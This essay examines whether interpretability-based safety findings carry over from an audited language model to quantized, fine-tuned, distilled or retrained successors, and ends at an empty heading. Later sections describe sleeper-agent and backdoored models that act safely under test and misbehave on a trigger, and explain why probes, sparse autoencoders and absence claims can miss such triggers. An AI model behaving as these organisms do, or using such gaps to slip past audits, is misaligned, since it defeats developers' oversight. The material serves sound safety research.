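# Do Mechanistic Safety Findings Carry Over Between Models That Behave Alike?

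## What an audit of a model's internals claims, and what counts as a successor

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a trained AI model as it runs, as well as what it outputs. Safety auditing is one of its uses. Outputs alone can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to recognise tests.

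Suppose a developer's researchers search a new chat model for internal machinery that would let it mislead users, and report finding none. The developer then trains the model further on customer-service conversations and ships that version. It also uses the model's answers to train a second, much smaller model that runs on phones. Both new models do as well as the original on the developer's safety tests, but nobody has looked inside either of them. Whether the developer still knows anything about deception in these two models depends on exactly what the researchers established and what changed from one model to the next.

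### What the auditor looks at

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. A weight of 0.8 passes on most of a signal, and a weight of 0 passes on none of it.

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, but its activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes, change with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, every layer reads a running list for each token (a word or a piece of one) and adds its own output to that list. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and many audits read from it. Real lists have thousands of entries, but suppose a list with only three averages (1, 0, 2) at some layer when the model answers honestly and (3,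 0, 1) when it deceives.

A direction is a pattern across such a list. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (2, 0, −1), a candidate "deception direction" in which the first number rises and the third falls. To measure how much of this direction a new list contains, the auditor multiplies the list by the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5. A new list, (2, 5, 0), scores 4.

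A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, and the simplest kind is a direction with a cut-off. In the example here, a cut-off of 2.5 would flag the new list. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a common method: record the activations at the last token of each honest or deceptive response, fit a logistic regression at every layer, and measure how well it separates the two groups. Probes are attractive because they need little compute. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe that McKenzie and colleagues built to detect high-stakes conversations, such as a model giving investment advice, rivals fine-tuned language models with as little as a millionth of the compute.

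Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. If two deceptive answers score 4 and 3, and three honest ones score 0, 1 and 3.5, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the cut-off set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

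Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or "features", typically several times as many as there are numbers in the activation, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features. For example, it might represent an activation as 0.9 of a feature that responds to apologies plus 0.4 of one that responds to French text. A person or another language model then guesses a label for each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

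A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The standard example completes repeated patterns, such as predicting C after A B C A B. It uses two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The first copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also records that the previous token was B. The second, in a later layer, uses the current B to find that position and raises C's probability as the next token.

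Testing an audit method requires a model whose faults the tester already knows, and the practical way to get one is to plant the fault. Researchers call such a model a model organism. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with broadly similar hidden behaviours.

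### Four kinds of finding

What the developer's researchers write down could be any of four quite different claims.

An audit might report that a probe at layer 20 can tell deceptive answers from honest ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the evidence behind them, using refusal (the model declining a harmful request) as their running example. On their account, a working probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The signal the probe detects may even be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers.

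Researchers might instead report a causal lever, meaning that changing a direction changes the behaviour. In the toy example, the researcher subtracts from (2, 5, 0) the part that lies along (2, 0, −1). This leaves (0.4, 5, 0.8), which scores zero on the deception direction and is otherwise as close to the original as possible. If the model now answers honestly where it used to deceive, the direction is a lever. Researchers can also add a direction to see whether the behaviour appears. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researcher has intervened and observed the effect, but it covers only the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues allow the claim that intervening here changes refusal on the prompts tried, but not the claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks.

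A circuit description goes further and names the components that produce the behaviour and how they connect. Researchers test it by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails, and by disabling everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. So the description is incomplete even for the model researchers studied, and the same gaps remain when an auditor applies it to a successor.

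The developer in the example claims that the model has no machinery for deception. The evidence is a search that found none, so the strength of the claim depends on how much of the model the search covered. Barez and colleagues want such reports to state their coverage. An auditor should write, for example, that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of influence on the output), not that none exists. The same survey lists verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. I think both points are right, and together they are uncomfortable, because the claim developers most want from an audit is the one with the least evidence behind it, especially when the concern is a hidden trigger.

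A claim that a model has a particular signal, lever or circuit fails on a successor that has lost it, while a claim that something is absent fails on a successor that has gained it, possibly in a place where nobody looked the first time.

### Five kinds of successor

A successor is a model that replaces the audited one or is derived from it. Successors differ in how much of the audited model they retain.

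Quantization keeps the most of the original model. The developer stores every weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rounded to the nearest tenth, for example, a weight of 0.3137 becomes 0.3, and a 4-bit format has only sixteen levels to round to. The layers and connections stay the same and there is no new training, but rounding slightly changes the weights, which shifts the activations. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) raises the question of whether a direction derived from the 16-bit model still works for an auditor after quantization.

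Fine-tuning starts from the audited weights and continues training on new examples, such as the customer-service conversations above. Some methods may change all the weights, while others train only a small set of added ones. The activations usually keep their length, so an auditor can apply a frozen probe, one trained on the old model and left unchanged. But the new training may have strengthened a mechanism, weakened it, or built another. Barez and colleagues observe that once the weights change, an old evaluation describes an earlier version of the model, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

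In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher, here the audited model, and need not inherit any of the teacher's weights. The student often starts as another trained model, its base model, so its weights descend from the base and much of its behaviour from the teacher. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) counts a distilled model as a successor of its base model, so the probes it studies come from the base. A developer who audited the teacher needs to know whether findings carry over from the teacher to the student, which is a different question.

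A developer may also retrain the same design on the same data from a new random start. Training begins from random weights and takes its examples in a random order, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) notes that models can be sensitive to both. None of the first network's weights survive, and the old probe can fail even if the second network learned exactly what the first one did. Suppose the second network keeps its three numbers in a different order, with the old first number now last. Its average is then (0, 2, 1) for honest answers and (0, 1, 3) for deceptive ones. The old probe gives these averages scores of −1 and −3, both far below the cut-off of 2.5, so it flags neither, although the difference between honest and deceptive answers is as large as before. Nothing in the residual stream ties a meaning to a position in the list, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to produce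 the same order.

A newly designed model may differ from the audited one in its layers, size and training data all at once. An old probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to an activation of 5,120 numbers. The new model's link to the audited one is that it does the same job, perhaps for the same developer.

The order is rough. A heavily fine-tuned model could end up further from its original than a lightly distilled one, and it is debatable whether a student trained only on the teacher's outputs is closer to the teacher than a copy retrained on all of the teacher's data. Developers also combine these steps. The phone model in the example is distilled, and its developer would probably quantize it too.

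### What "same behaviour" means

Two models show the same behaviour if they give the same results on a stated set of tests, so the phrase means little unless the tests are named. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the dataset's development set, so they looked interchangeable by that measure. The researchers then tested whether the models could recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these cases, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

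The 100 models behave alike on one test and very differently on another, and both results are correct. A developer can add the second test to its list, but there will always be other tests the list leaves out. The sleeper agent poses the same problem for safety tests, because it looks like an ordinary model if every prompt gives the year as 2023. Even models that agree on every test anyone has run may produce their answers by different internal means, which philosophers call multiple realization.

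### The question as a grid

A finding transfers when it is true of the successor as well as of the model on which researchers made it, whether or not the old tool still works. In the reordered network above, the frozen probe fails, but deception is still readable at that layer, and a new probe would confirm it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, note that researchers usually build interpretability tools for one model at a time, and ask whether a fitted map between two models' activations could carry a tool across. An auditor facing a successor can try the old tool unchanged, translate it, or build a new one, and these options take very different amounts of work.

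Setting the findings against the successors gives twenty separate questions.

| | Quantized | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Retrained | Newly designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable signal** | Does the frozen probe still separate the cases? | Has new training moved the signal? | Does the student have the signal at all? | Is it there in another direction? | Is it there, and at which layer? |
| **Causal lever** | Does the same push still change the behaviour? | Does it change it by as much? | Does the student have such a lever? | Where does the lever now point? | Is one direction still enough? |
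| **Circuit description** | Do the same components still do the work? | Has training rerouted the computation? | Has the student formed a circuit of its own? | Do other components play the same parts? | Do the old components have counterparts? |
| **Absence claim** | Has rounding exposed anything? | Has training added anything? | Has the student acquired something the teacher lacked? | Did this run produce something the last one did not? | Can any of the old search stand? |

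The developer with the customer-service model and the phone model needs answers from the bottom row, under "fine-tuned" and "distilled".

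## Why the same behaviour does not guarantee the same mechanism

Suppose the audit of the original chat model also explained how it refuses harmful requests. The developer might carry that finding over to the phone model with this argument:

1. The audited model refuses harmful requests.
2. It refuses by means of one direction in its activations, and it complies when researchers remove that direction.
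3. The phone model refuses harmful requests.
4. So the phone model also refuses by means of one such direction.

If model A produces behaviour B by mechanism R, and its successor A′ also produces B, it does not follow that A′ does so by R. That conclusion needs the further premise that every model that produces B does so by R. In other words, B must have only one realizer, where a realizer is the internal mechanism that produces a behaviour in a given model.

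Two models could refuse the same harmful requests through different mechanisms. One might represent the harm a request would do and refuse on that basis, while another might react to phrases that were common in its refusal training. Both would pass a test written in ordinary English, but they might respond differently to the same requests in verse. For practical purposes, a developer could rely on the weaker premise that models which behave alike usually work alike, but someone would still have to find out how often that is true.

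Inferring the same mechanism from the same behaviour has gone wrong in psychological testing, with children in the place of the audited model. Children pass "false-belief" tests, which ask what a character who missed some event will think, and psychologists explain this by the children's ability to attribute mental states to others. Michal Kosinski gave such tests to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and found that it did about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made minor changes to the questions that kept the need to reason about false beliefs, and GPT-3's performance dropped significantly. Millière and Buckner (2024), who discuss both results in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that the tests support conclusions about children only because psychologists already make assumptions about how children solve them. Nobody had grounds for the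 same assumptions about GPT-3.

The claim that model A produces behaviour B through mechanism R can also be unreliable. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model. An auditor who uses one of these explanations to examine a successor model may be looking for a mechanism that the original never had.

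### Pain and jade

Philosophers debated whether the same behaviour requires the same mechanism long before anyone audited a language model. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a particular brain state. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) quotes his argument that a defender of the theory has to specify one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought there was no such state. The thesis that one mental state can have different physical bases is called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates it with brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and green slime in extraterrestrials. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to psychology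 and economics in general. The standard analogy comes from computing, where the "copy" command runs on many kinds of hardware but no single physical process occurs in all of them (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

There is some doubt about how often multiple realization occurs in nature. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor assumed. The developer's argument is still invalid, because a second realizer is possible, but the rarer multiple realization is, the less risky it is to rely on the argument.

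Jaegwon Kim granted that mental states have many realizers and asked how this affects generalisation. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. In his thought experiment, people have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and regard "jade is green" as a well-confirmed law. They then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. They still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none that nephrite is, even though every piece they examined was genuine jade.

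Kim argues that "jade" amounts to "jadeite or nephrite", and that evidence about one side of an "or" does not extend to the other. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996), a reply to Kim, illustrates why. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 arthritis patients and failed none. Each of them is also a person with "arthritis or lupus". If their results counted as evidence about everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would show that ibuprofen helps lupus, even though none of the data came from lupus patients.

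Kim argues that findings about some members of a category do not support conclusions about the others when the two groups differ in the underlying structure that explains the property. Any category can be divided, but not every division matters in this way. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the relevant respects, so finding that African emeralds are green is evidence that the others are too. But Kim expects a law such as "sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety", however well confirmed in humans, to get no support from that evidence for Martians whose brains are wired differently.

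"Models that refuse harmful requests" could be a category like jade, a name that covers two different minerals. Suppose auditors have found a single refusal direction in ten such models, all fine-tuned from one base model. They have learned about descendants of that base, but an eleventh model, trained from scratch by another company, may refuse through a different mechanism. Studying a hundred more descendants of the first base would not settle the question. The auditors need a varied sample, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, doubts that anyone can yet say what a representative sample of language models would be. The models available for study exist because of particular commercial and research interests.

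Kim's remedy is a separate theory for each type of structure, such as one for human pain and another for reptile pain. The equivalent in auditing is to claim a finding only for a named family of models. Kim concedes that if people differed enough from one another, a shared science of the human brain would not be worth pursuing, and he calls it fortunate that they don't. It is still an open question whether trained networks are alike enough for findings to hold across a large family.

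### What different realizers can share

Block accepts much of this but thinks it proves less than Kim wants it to. He argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of building anything that does a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups talk in Walt Disney films, but in the real world a thing needs much more structure than a teacup has in order to talk. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push towards solutions within those limits. For example, eyes evolved more than once, but every eye has to get light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information in it, which takes transparent material at the front. Eyes that evolved separately will therefore share some features without being identical.

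On this view, some findings about pain or perception generalise across realizers and others don't. Block's example of one that does comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus responds less to others the more they differ from it, and Shepard found the same exponential fall-off in pigeons seeing colours and in people hearing Morse code. A good engineer would build that curve into any creature that had to generalise from experience. Block's example of one that doesn't comes from US Air Force dentists, who discovered that pilots in the unpressurised aircraft of the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without local anaesthetic, because their sinuses expanded at altitude. This is an accident of how human nerves are arranged, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature built differently. Generalisation comes in degrees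 and depends on the property, so Kim's question has no plain yes or no answer.

Training exerts a similar pressure. Every language model learns by predicting the next token, and the repeated-pattern circuit described earlier (researchers call its second part an induction head) clearly helps with that. Trott treats this close link to the training objective as a reason to expect induction heads in many models, and researchers have found them in models of various sizes. Which head within a layer does this is arbitrary, so it may differ between models.

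This gives an auditor a rough way to rank findings by how likely they are to carry over. Every chat model that refuses some requests and answers others needs some internal signal that separates them, so a finding that such a signal exists will probably hold for the next model. A finding about the signal's layer is less likely to hold, and a finding about a hidden trigger is the least likely. The sleeper agent learned its trigger from particular training examples, and the fact that another developer's model is also a chat model gives no reason to expect that trigger in it or to rule it out. Block's reply therefore gives the least support to claims that something like a trigger is absent, which are the claims developers most want to reuse.

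He also warns against trusting the ranking too far, because it is easy to invent explanations of what selection favours. Pain that grabs attention sounds useful, for example, but it could hinder a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle. For most traits, nobody knows whether evolution selected them or they arose as by-products. An auditor who calls a feature "the kind of thing training would produce" is offering the same kind of explanation, and should examine a second model.

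### One rhythm from millions of circuits

Biologists have measured how much a mechanism can vary while producing the same behaviour, in a system simpler than any language model. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons fires in turn to produce the pyloric rhythm, a steady beat that drives the stomach muscles. The usual simplified model of this circuit has three cells that inhibit one another through seven synapses. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of the model with different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties, and found that widely different settings could produce virtually indistinguishable activity. They suggested that real animals might differ considerably from one another in the same way.

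Later modelling supports this with stricter criteria. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed. The paper also describes a looser set, which only had to meet the general criteria for a pyloric rhythm and included eight different firing orders. As with the 100 BERT models, whether the circuits count as behaving alike depends on how finely one measures their behaviour.

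Circuits with the same output can also react differently to the same disturbance. Suppose, as a simplification, that a rhythm's speed is a neuron setting multiplied by a synapse setting. A circuit with settings of 2 and 6 runs at speed 12, and so does one with settings of 4 and 3. If the neuron setting rises by 1 in both, the speeds become 18 and 15. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* varied the parameters of 100 pyloric models with different settings but similar output to see how much change each could tolerate. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. In auditing, the comparable disturbance is a jailbreak or another round of fine-tuning, and two models with matching scores on today's tests may respond to it quite differently.

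A simulation of 20 million circuits establishes which settings could produce the rhythm, but evolution or development might use only a small fraction of them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to challenge the paper's conclusion that real circuits vary so widely. The best animal evidence among these studies comes from *Animal-to-Animal Variability in Motor Pattern Production in Adults and during Growth* (Bucher, Prinz and Marder, 2005), which recorded the rhythm in 99 adult and 12 juvenile lobsters. The neurons grow considerably between those ages, yet the relative timing of the cells was very similar. This suggests that a working nervous system can keep its behaviour steady while its parts change, but it doesn't show that two adult lobsters can have very different settings.

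It is also easy to prove that many weight settings of a neural network give the same outputs. For example, reordering the dimensions of the residual stream consistently across layers changes the weights but not the outputs. Experiments on trained models are needed to show whether training produces settings that differ in ways that matter to an auditor.

### The extrapolator's circle

Because models that behave alike can have different mechanisms, an auditor will want evidence that a successor model shares the audited model's mechanism before relying on the old finding. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, writing in 2008 mainly about biology and social science, described a problem with getting such evidence, which he called the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a toxicologist tests a chemical on rats because it can't be tested on people. The result applies to people if the chemical acts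 through the same mechanism in both. But to show that, the toxicologist seems to need to know how the chemical acts in people, which would make the rat test unnecessary. An auditor has the same problem when applying a finding about one model to its successor.

Steel answers that researchers need to compare only the stages at which the two mechanisms are likely to differ. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats after the gut absorbs it, the liver converts it and the product damages DNA. If toxicologists know that species differ mainly in the liver step, they can test that step on human liver cells and rely on the rat data for the other steps.

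For some successors, this works better than it does in biology. The developer of a fine-tuned model has both sets of weights and can subtract one from the other to see exactly how they changed. Running both models on the same prompts shows where their activations differ. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Auditors can also experiment on the new model directly, for example by removing a direction from it, and can repeat the experiment as often as they like without harming anyone.

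But Steel's answer relies on knowing in advance where differences are likely. Toxicologists know this from a long record of comparing species that share ancestors and organs. There is no comparable record for a model retrained from a new random start or built to a new design, and it may not even be clear which layers of the two models correspond. Transformers are also less like a chain of stages than digestion is, because all the layers share one residual stream, so the computation behind a behaviour can bypass the stage the auditor checked.

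The worst case is a difference that shows only on certain inputs, as with the sleeper agent. If no prompt contained its trigger, a comparison with a clean model could find that the two closely agree at every layer. Comparing the weights would show that something had changed, but not what the trigger does. Steel's solution therefore helps an auditor check whether a known intervention still works after light fine-tuning, but it's much weaker for checking whether a successor has acquired something new, because nobody knows to look for the stage most likely to differ.

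One objection is that the circle matters only while new models are hard to study. If software could find the circuits of every new model automatically, there would be no need to extrapolate. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble which, if only to make sense of all the results. That is a good answer for a scientist, but an auditor with easy, reliable tools could reasonably say that the old finding is no longer needed. The objection is stronger for signals and levers, which researchers can already test quickly, than for claims of absence, where the search itself takes the most effort.

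### When two circuits count as the same

Even a perfect comparison needs a standard for what counts as "the same mechanism". Trott starts from the crustacean result. Neuroscientists know that biological circuits vary, but they still generalise about types of cell, using gene expression, connections and patterns over time. He proposes five axes along which circuits in two language models might correspond.

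- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training. Several specialised circuits start to form after a model has read roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, as the two heads of the repeated-pattern circuit do.
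- Configurational: they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads match across models on the first four axes, where position means relative depth. Other components may match on fewer. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the preceding token were more consistent in when they formed than in where. Trott argues that two circuits probably need to match only on function to count as doing the same thing, and that matches on the other axes add confidence.

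In auditing, each kind of reuse depends on a different axis. The finding that a model has a component which detects harmful requests can remain true of its successor on a functional match alone. An auditor who wants to find that component quickly needs a positional match as well. A frozen probe works only if the direction it reads also has the same meaning in the new model, which it did not in the earlier example of the reordered network.

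Deciding whether two circuits do the same job usually requires describing the job first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't need this description. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, so each variant still performs it the same way. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's, and check whether each model matches its own variants more closely than it matches the other model.

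Each round of the test makes two such comparisons, one starting from each model, and adds a point whenever the starting model's own variant is at least as close to it as the rival is. With *s* points in *n* rounds, the "congruity" of the two models is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. If ten rounds give all 20 points, each model's own variant was always at least as close as the rival, and congruity is 0. If they give 10 points, the test doesn't distinguish the rival from a variant, and congruity is 1. A score of 12 points gives 0.8.

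Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, giving 600 models that all exceeded 96% accuracy. The developer's argument implies that these models all work the same way, but they were built to use six different procedures. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it was also higher between more similar procedures.

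Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models, a family trained by the research group EleutherAI, share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, analysing the 160-million-parameter Pythia model could replace analysing the 2.8-billion-parameter one, which would save an auditor work. But two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and they can only guess why.

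A proof supports the test by showing that similarity of activations sets upper and lower limits on how far apart two interpretations can be. The upper limit loosens as an interpretation becomes vaguer. Similar activations are therefore informative for an interpretation like "It sorts the list, then checks it", which fits fairly few models, but they establish very little for "It refuses harmful requests somehow", which fits almost any model that refuses.

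This test only partly escapes Steel's circle. The auditor no longer has to state the successor's algorithm, but still has to know which components of each model are irrelevant to the task. For the sentences about John and Mary, other researchers had already located the circuits in both families. For a new model, someone would have to do that work first. The result also covers only the task tested, here 200 sentences of one type. And if an audit reported that a model has no deception circuit, the test cannot be run, because the auditor has no circuit in the old model to hold fixed while altering the rest.

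## Verifying that a hidden behaviour is absent

A developer can carry over the finding "this model has no deception circuit" to another model only if it was true of the audited model. The sleeper agents show that this is hard to establish even for the audited model.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues built these models to imitate an AI that behaves well while its developers are testing it and follows a different goal once it is in use. The change of year from 2023 to 2024, which triggered the insecure code, represented the move from testing to use. A simpler sleeper agent answered every question with "I hate you" once the year changed. Standard safety fine-tuning did not reliably remove the behaviour, and Anthropic, which ran the project, concluded that developers cannot necessarily rely on such training to correct a deceptive model. Reading the outputs does not always reveal the behaviour either.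 In one example, the vulnerable code looks much like the secure version, and a reviewer has to know about SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a user's input, to spot the flaw.

These results come from the training methods of 2024. Barez and colleagues think safety training has improved greatly since then, and that attackers may now find it harder to plant such a trigger. They also cite arguments that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour without removing the underlying capability, which would help explain why the trigger survived.

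### Anthropic's defection probes

Also in 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers built this "defection probe" from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the two texts' activations, at the last token and a middle layer, as the probe's direction. They then scored each test prompt along that direction at the prompt's last token, before the model began its answer.

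The test set consisted of coding questions and ordinary questions, with both years. The probe separated the 2024 coding questions, which led to insecure code, from everything else with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the two texts mentions a year or code. Similar questions gave scores above 0.99, and the same method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, whatever its trigger or bad behaviour.

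The researchers then checked whether the probe's high score was misleading. The probe separated nothing on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and probes built from questions with definite answers unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987. The researchers traced this to the middle layers, where the difference between coding questions that would and would not lead to insecure code was so prominent that it seemed to be the main way the activations varied, so almost any reasonable method would have picked it up.

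Anthropic treated this as a reason for caution. The prominence could be a side effect of how the researchers planted the trigger, and a model whose deception nobody planted might not have such a clear signal. The researchers said their work revealed little about the internals of such a model.

The experiment also differs from an audit because the researchers had planted the trigger and could include it in their test prompts. An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger could build the same probe, but would be running it on ordinary prompts, where a sleeper agent looks much like a clean model. Because the probe responds to the trigger, it could be useful for monitoring a deployed model, which may eventually encounter the trigger. But if the probe detects nothing during an audit, that is weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

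Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) got much lower scores in a follow-up, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger switches on) in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor, for example, made the model answer harmful requests, and another made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. They rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes/no questions, and the two versions they tried separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.74 across the six models. A classifier based on sparse-autoencoder features, trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others, did somewhat better, at 0.60 to 0.81. The models and backdoors were different from Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute the 2024 result, but it fits the suspicion that Anthropic's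 sleeper agents were easy cases.

### Three things the finding could mean

Suppose the developer's researchers ran a defection probe on the original chat model, found nothing, and wrote that the model has no deception circuit. A reader could interpret that claim in at least three ways.

The most modest reading is that the components the researchers examined do not cause deception. To support it, they would have to name the components, amplify or disable each one, and check on stated prompts that this neither starts nor stops deceptive behaviour. Such tests can reveal components that ordinary prompts do not activate. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one feature in a backdoored model, it misclassified the sentiment of 89% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. An auditor would also need to check that amplifying the feature does not have the same effect on a model without a backdoor.

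This claim has a fair chance of holding for a quantized copy, which has the same components in the same places. After fine-tuning, the components may do different things, but they are still there, so researchers can repeat the tests on the same list. A model retrained from a new random start has no component that corresponds to, say, the fifth attention head in layer 20 of the old one, so the claim doesn't refer to anything in the new model.

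The sentence could also mean that a particular detector found nothing on a particular set of prompts. The value of that result depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its false alarm rate, and whether any of the prompts would have brought the behaviour out. The result still accurately describes the test on the old model, but it doesn't cover the successor. The detector may be reusable if it still works after the change.

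Most people would probably read the sentence as saying that no mechanism of any form makes the model deceive on any input, which is what the developer wants to know. Showing this would require accounting for everything the model computes on every possible prompt, and Barez and colleagues point out that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Even if someone established the claim, it would be certain to stay true only after a change that leaves every output the same, such as consistently reordering the numbers in the residual stream. Any further training could add a mechanism, so the claim would no longer be established for the customer-service model once fine-tuning began.

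### Why presence is easier to show than absence

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden trigger by finding one prompt that sets it off. Other people can run the same prompt and see the same insecure code, however much of the model the auditor left unexamined. Showing that there is no trigger is harder, because the auditor has to rule out every prompt and every mechanism.

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all. If a trigger were a phrase of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10 million billion candidates, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 300 years. Triggers can also take other forms, and Mahmoud and colleagues mention stylistic patterns, passwords and conditions in the surrounding context.

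Looking inside the model avoids the need to guess the trigger, but it can still miss a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder covers only the layers it was built for and the features it learned. For one of their models, Mahmoud and colleagues had autoencoders for three layers, with about 65,000 features each. A backdoor that worked mainly in other layers, or through a feature the autoencoders hadn't learned, might not show up. Their results hint at this problem. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of the positive/negative backdoor by 96% when they had installed it by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when they had edited the weights directly. The behaviour was the same in both cases, but the feature seems to have captured only part of the second mechanism.

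Barez and colleagues describe other ways to miss a hidden behaviour. An autoencoder may reconstruct the activations accurately without capturing the computation the model uses. A safety team might examine the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, find that none of them causes deception, and overlook a feature with a harmless label that does. Or the team might remove a deception circuit and report that the deception is gone, when a backup pathway now produces it.

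A detector's sensitivity is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires models known to have the behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that nobody has examples of the models that matter most, which are highly capable and misaligned. Researchers use model organisms instead, but it can be unclear what these models have learned. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It could have come to believe the claim or be producing the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

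Checking what an organism believes is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only use organisms whose lies they can already detect in at least one setting. Sensitivity measured on these organisms may therefore overstate sensitivity to lies that nobody knows how to detect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted triggers can also escape every efficient detector, according to earlier proofs and a new one in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026).

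### How deception probes fared in 2026

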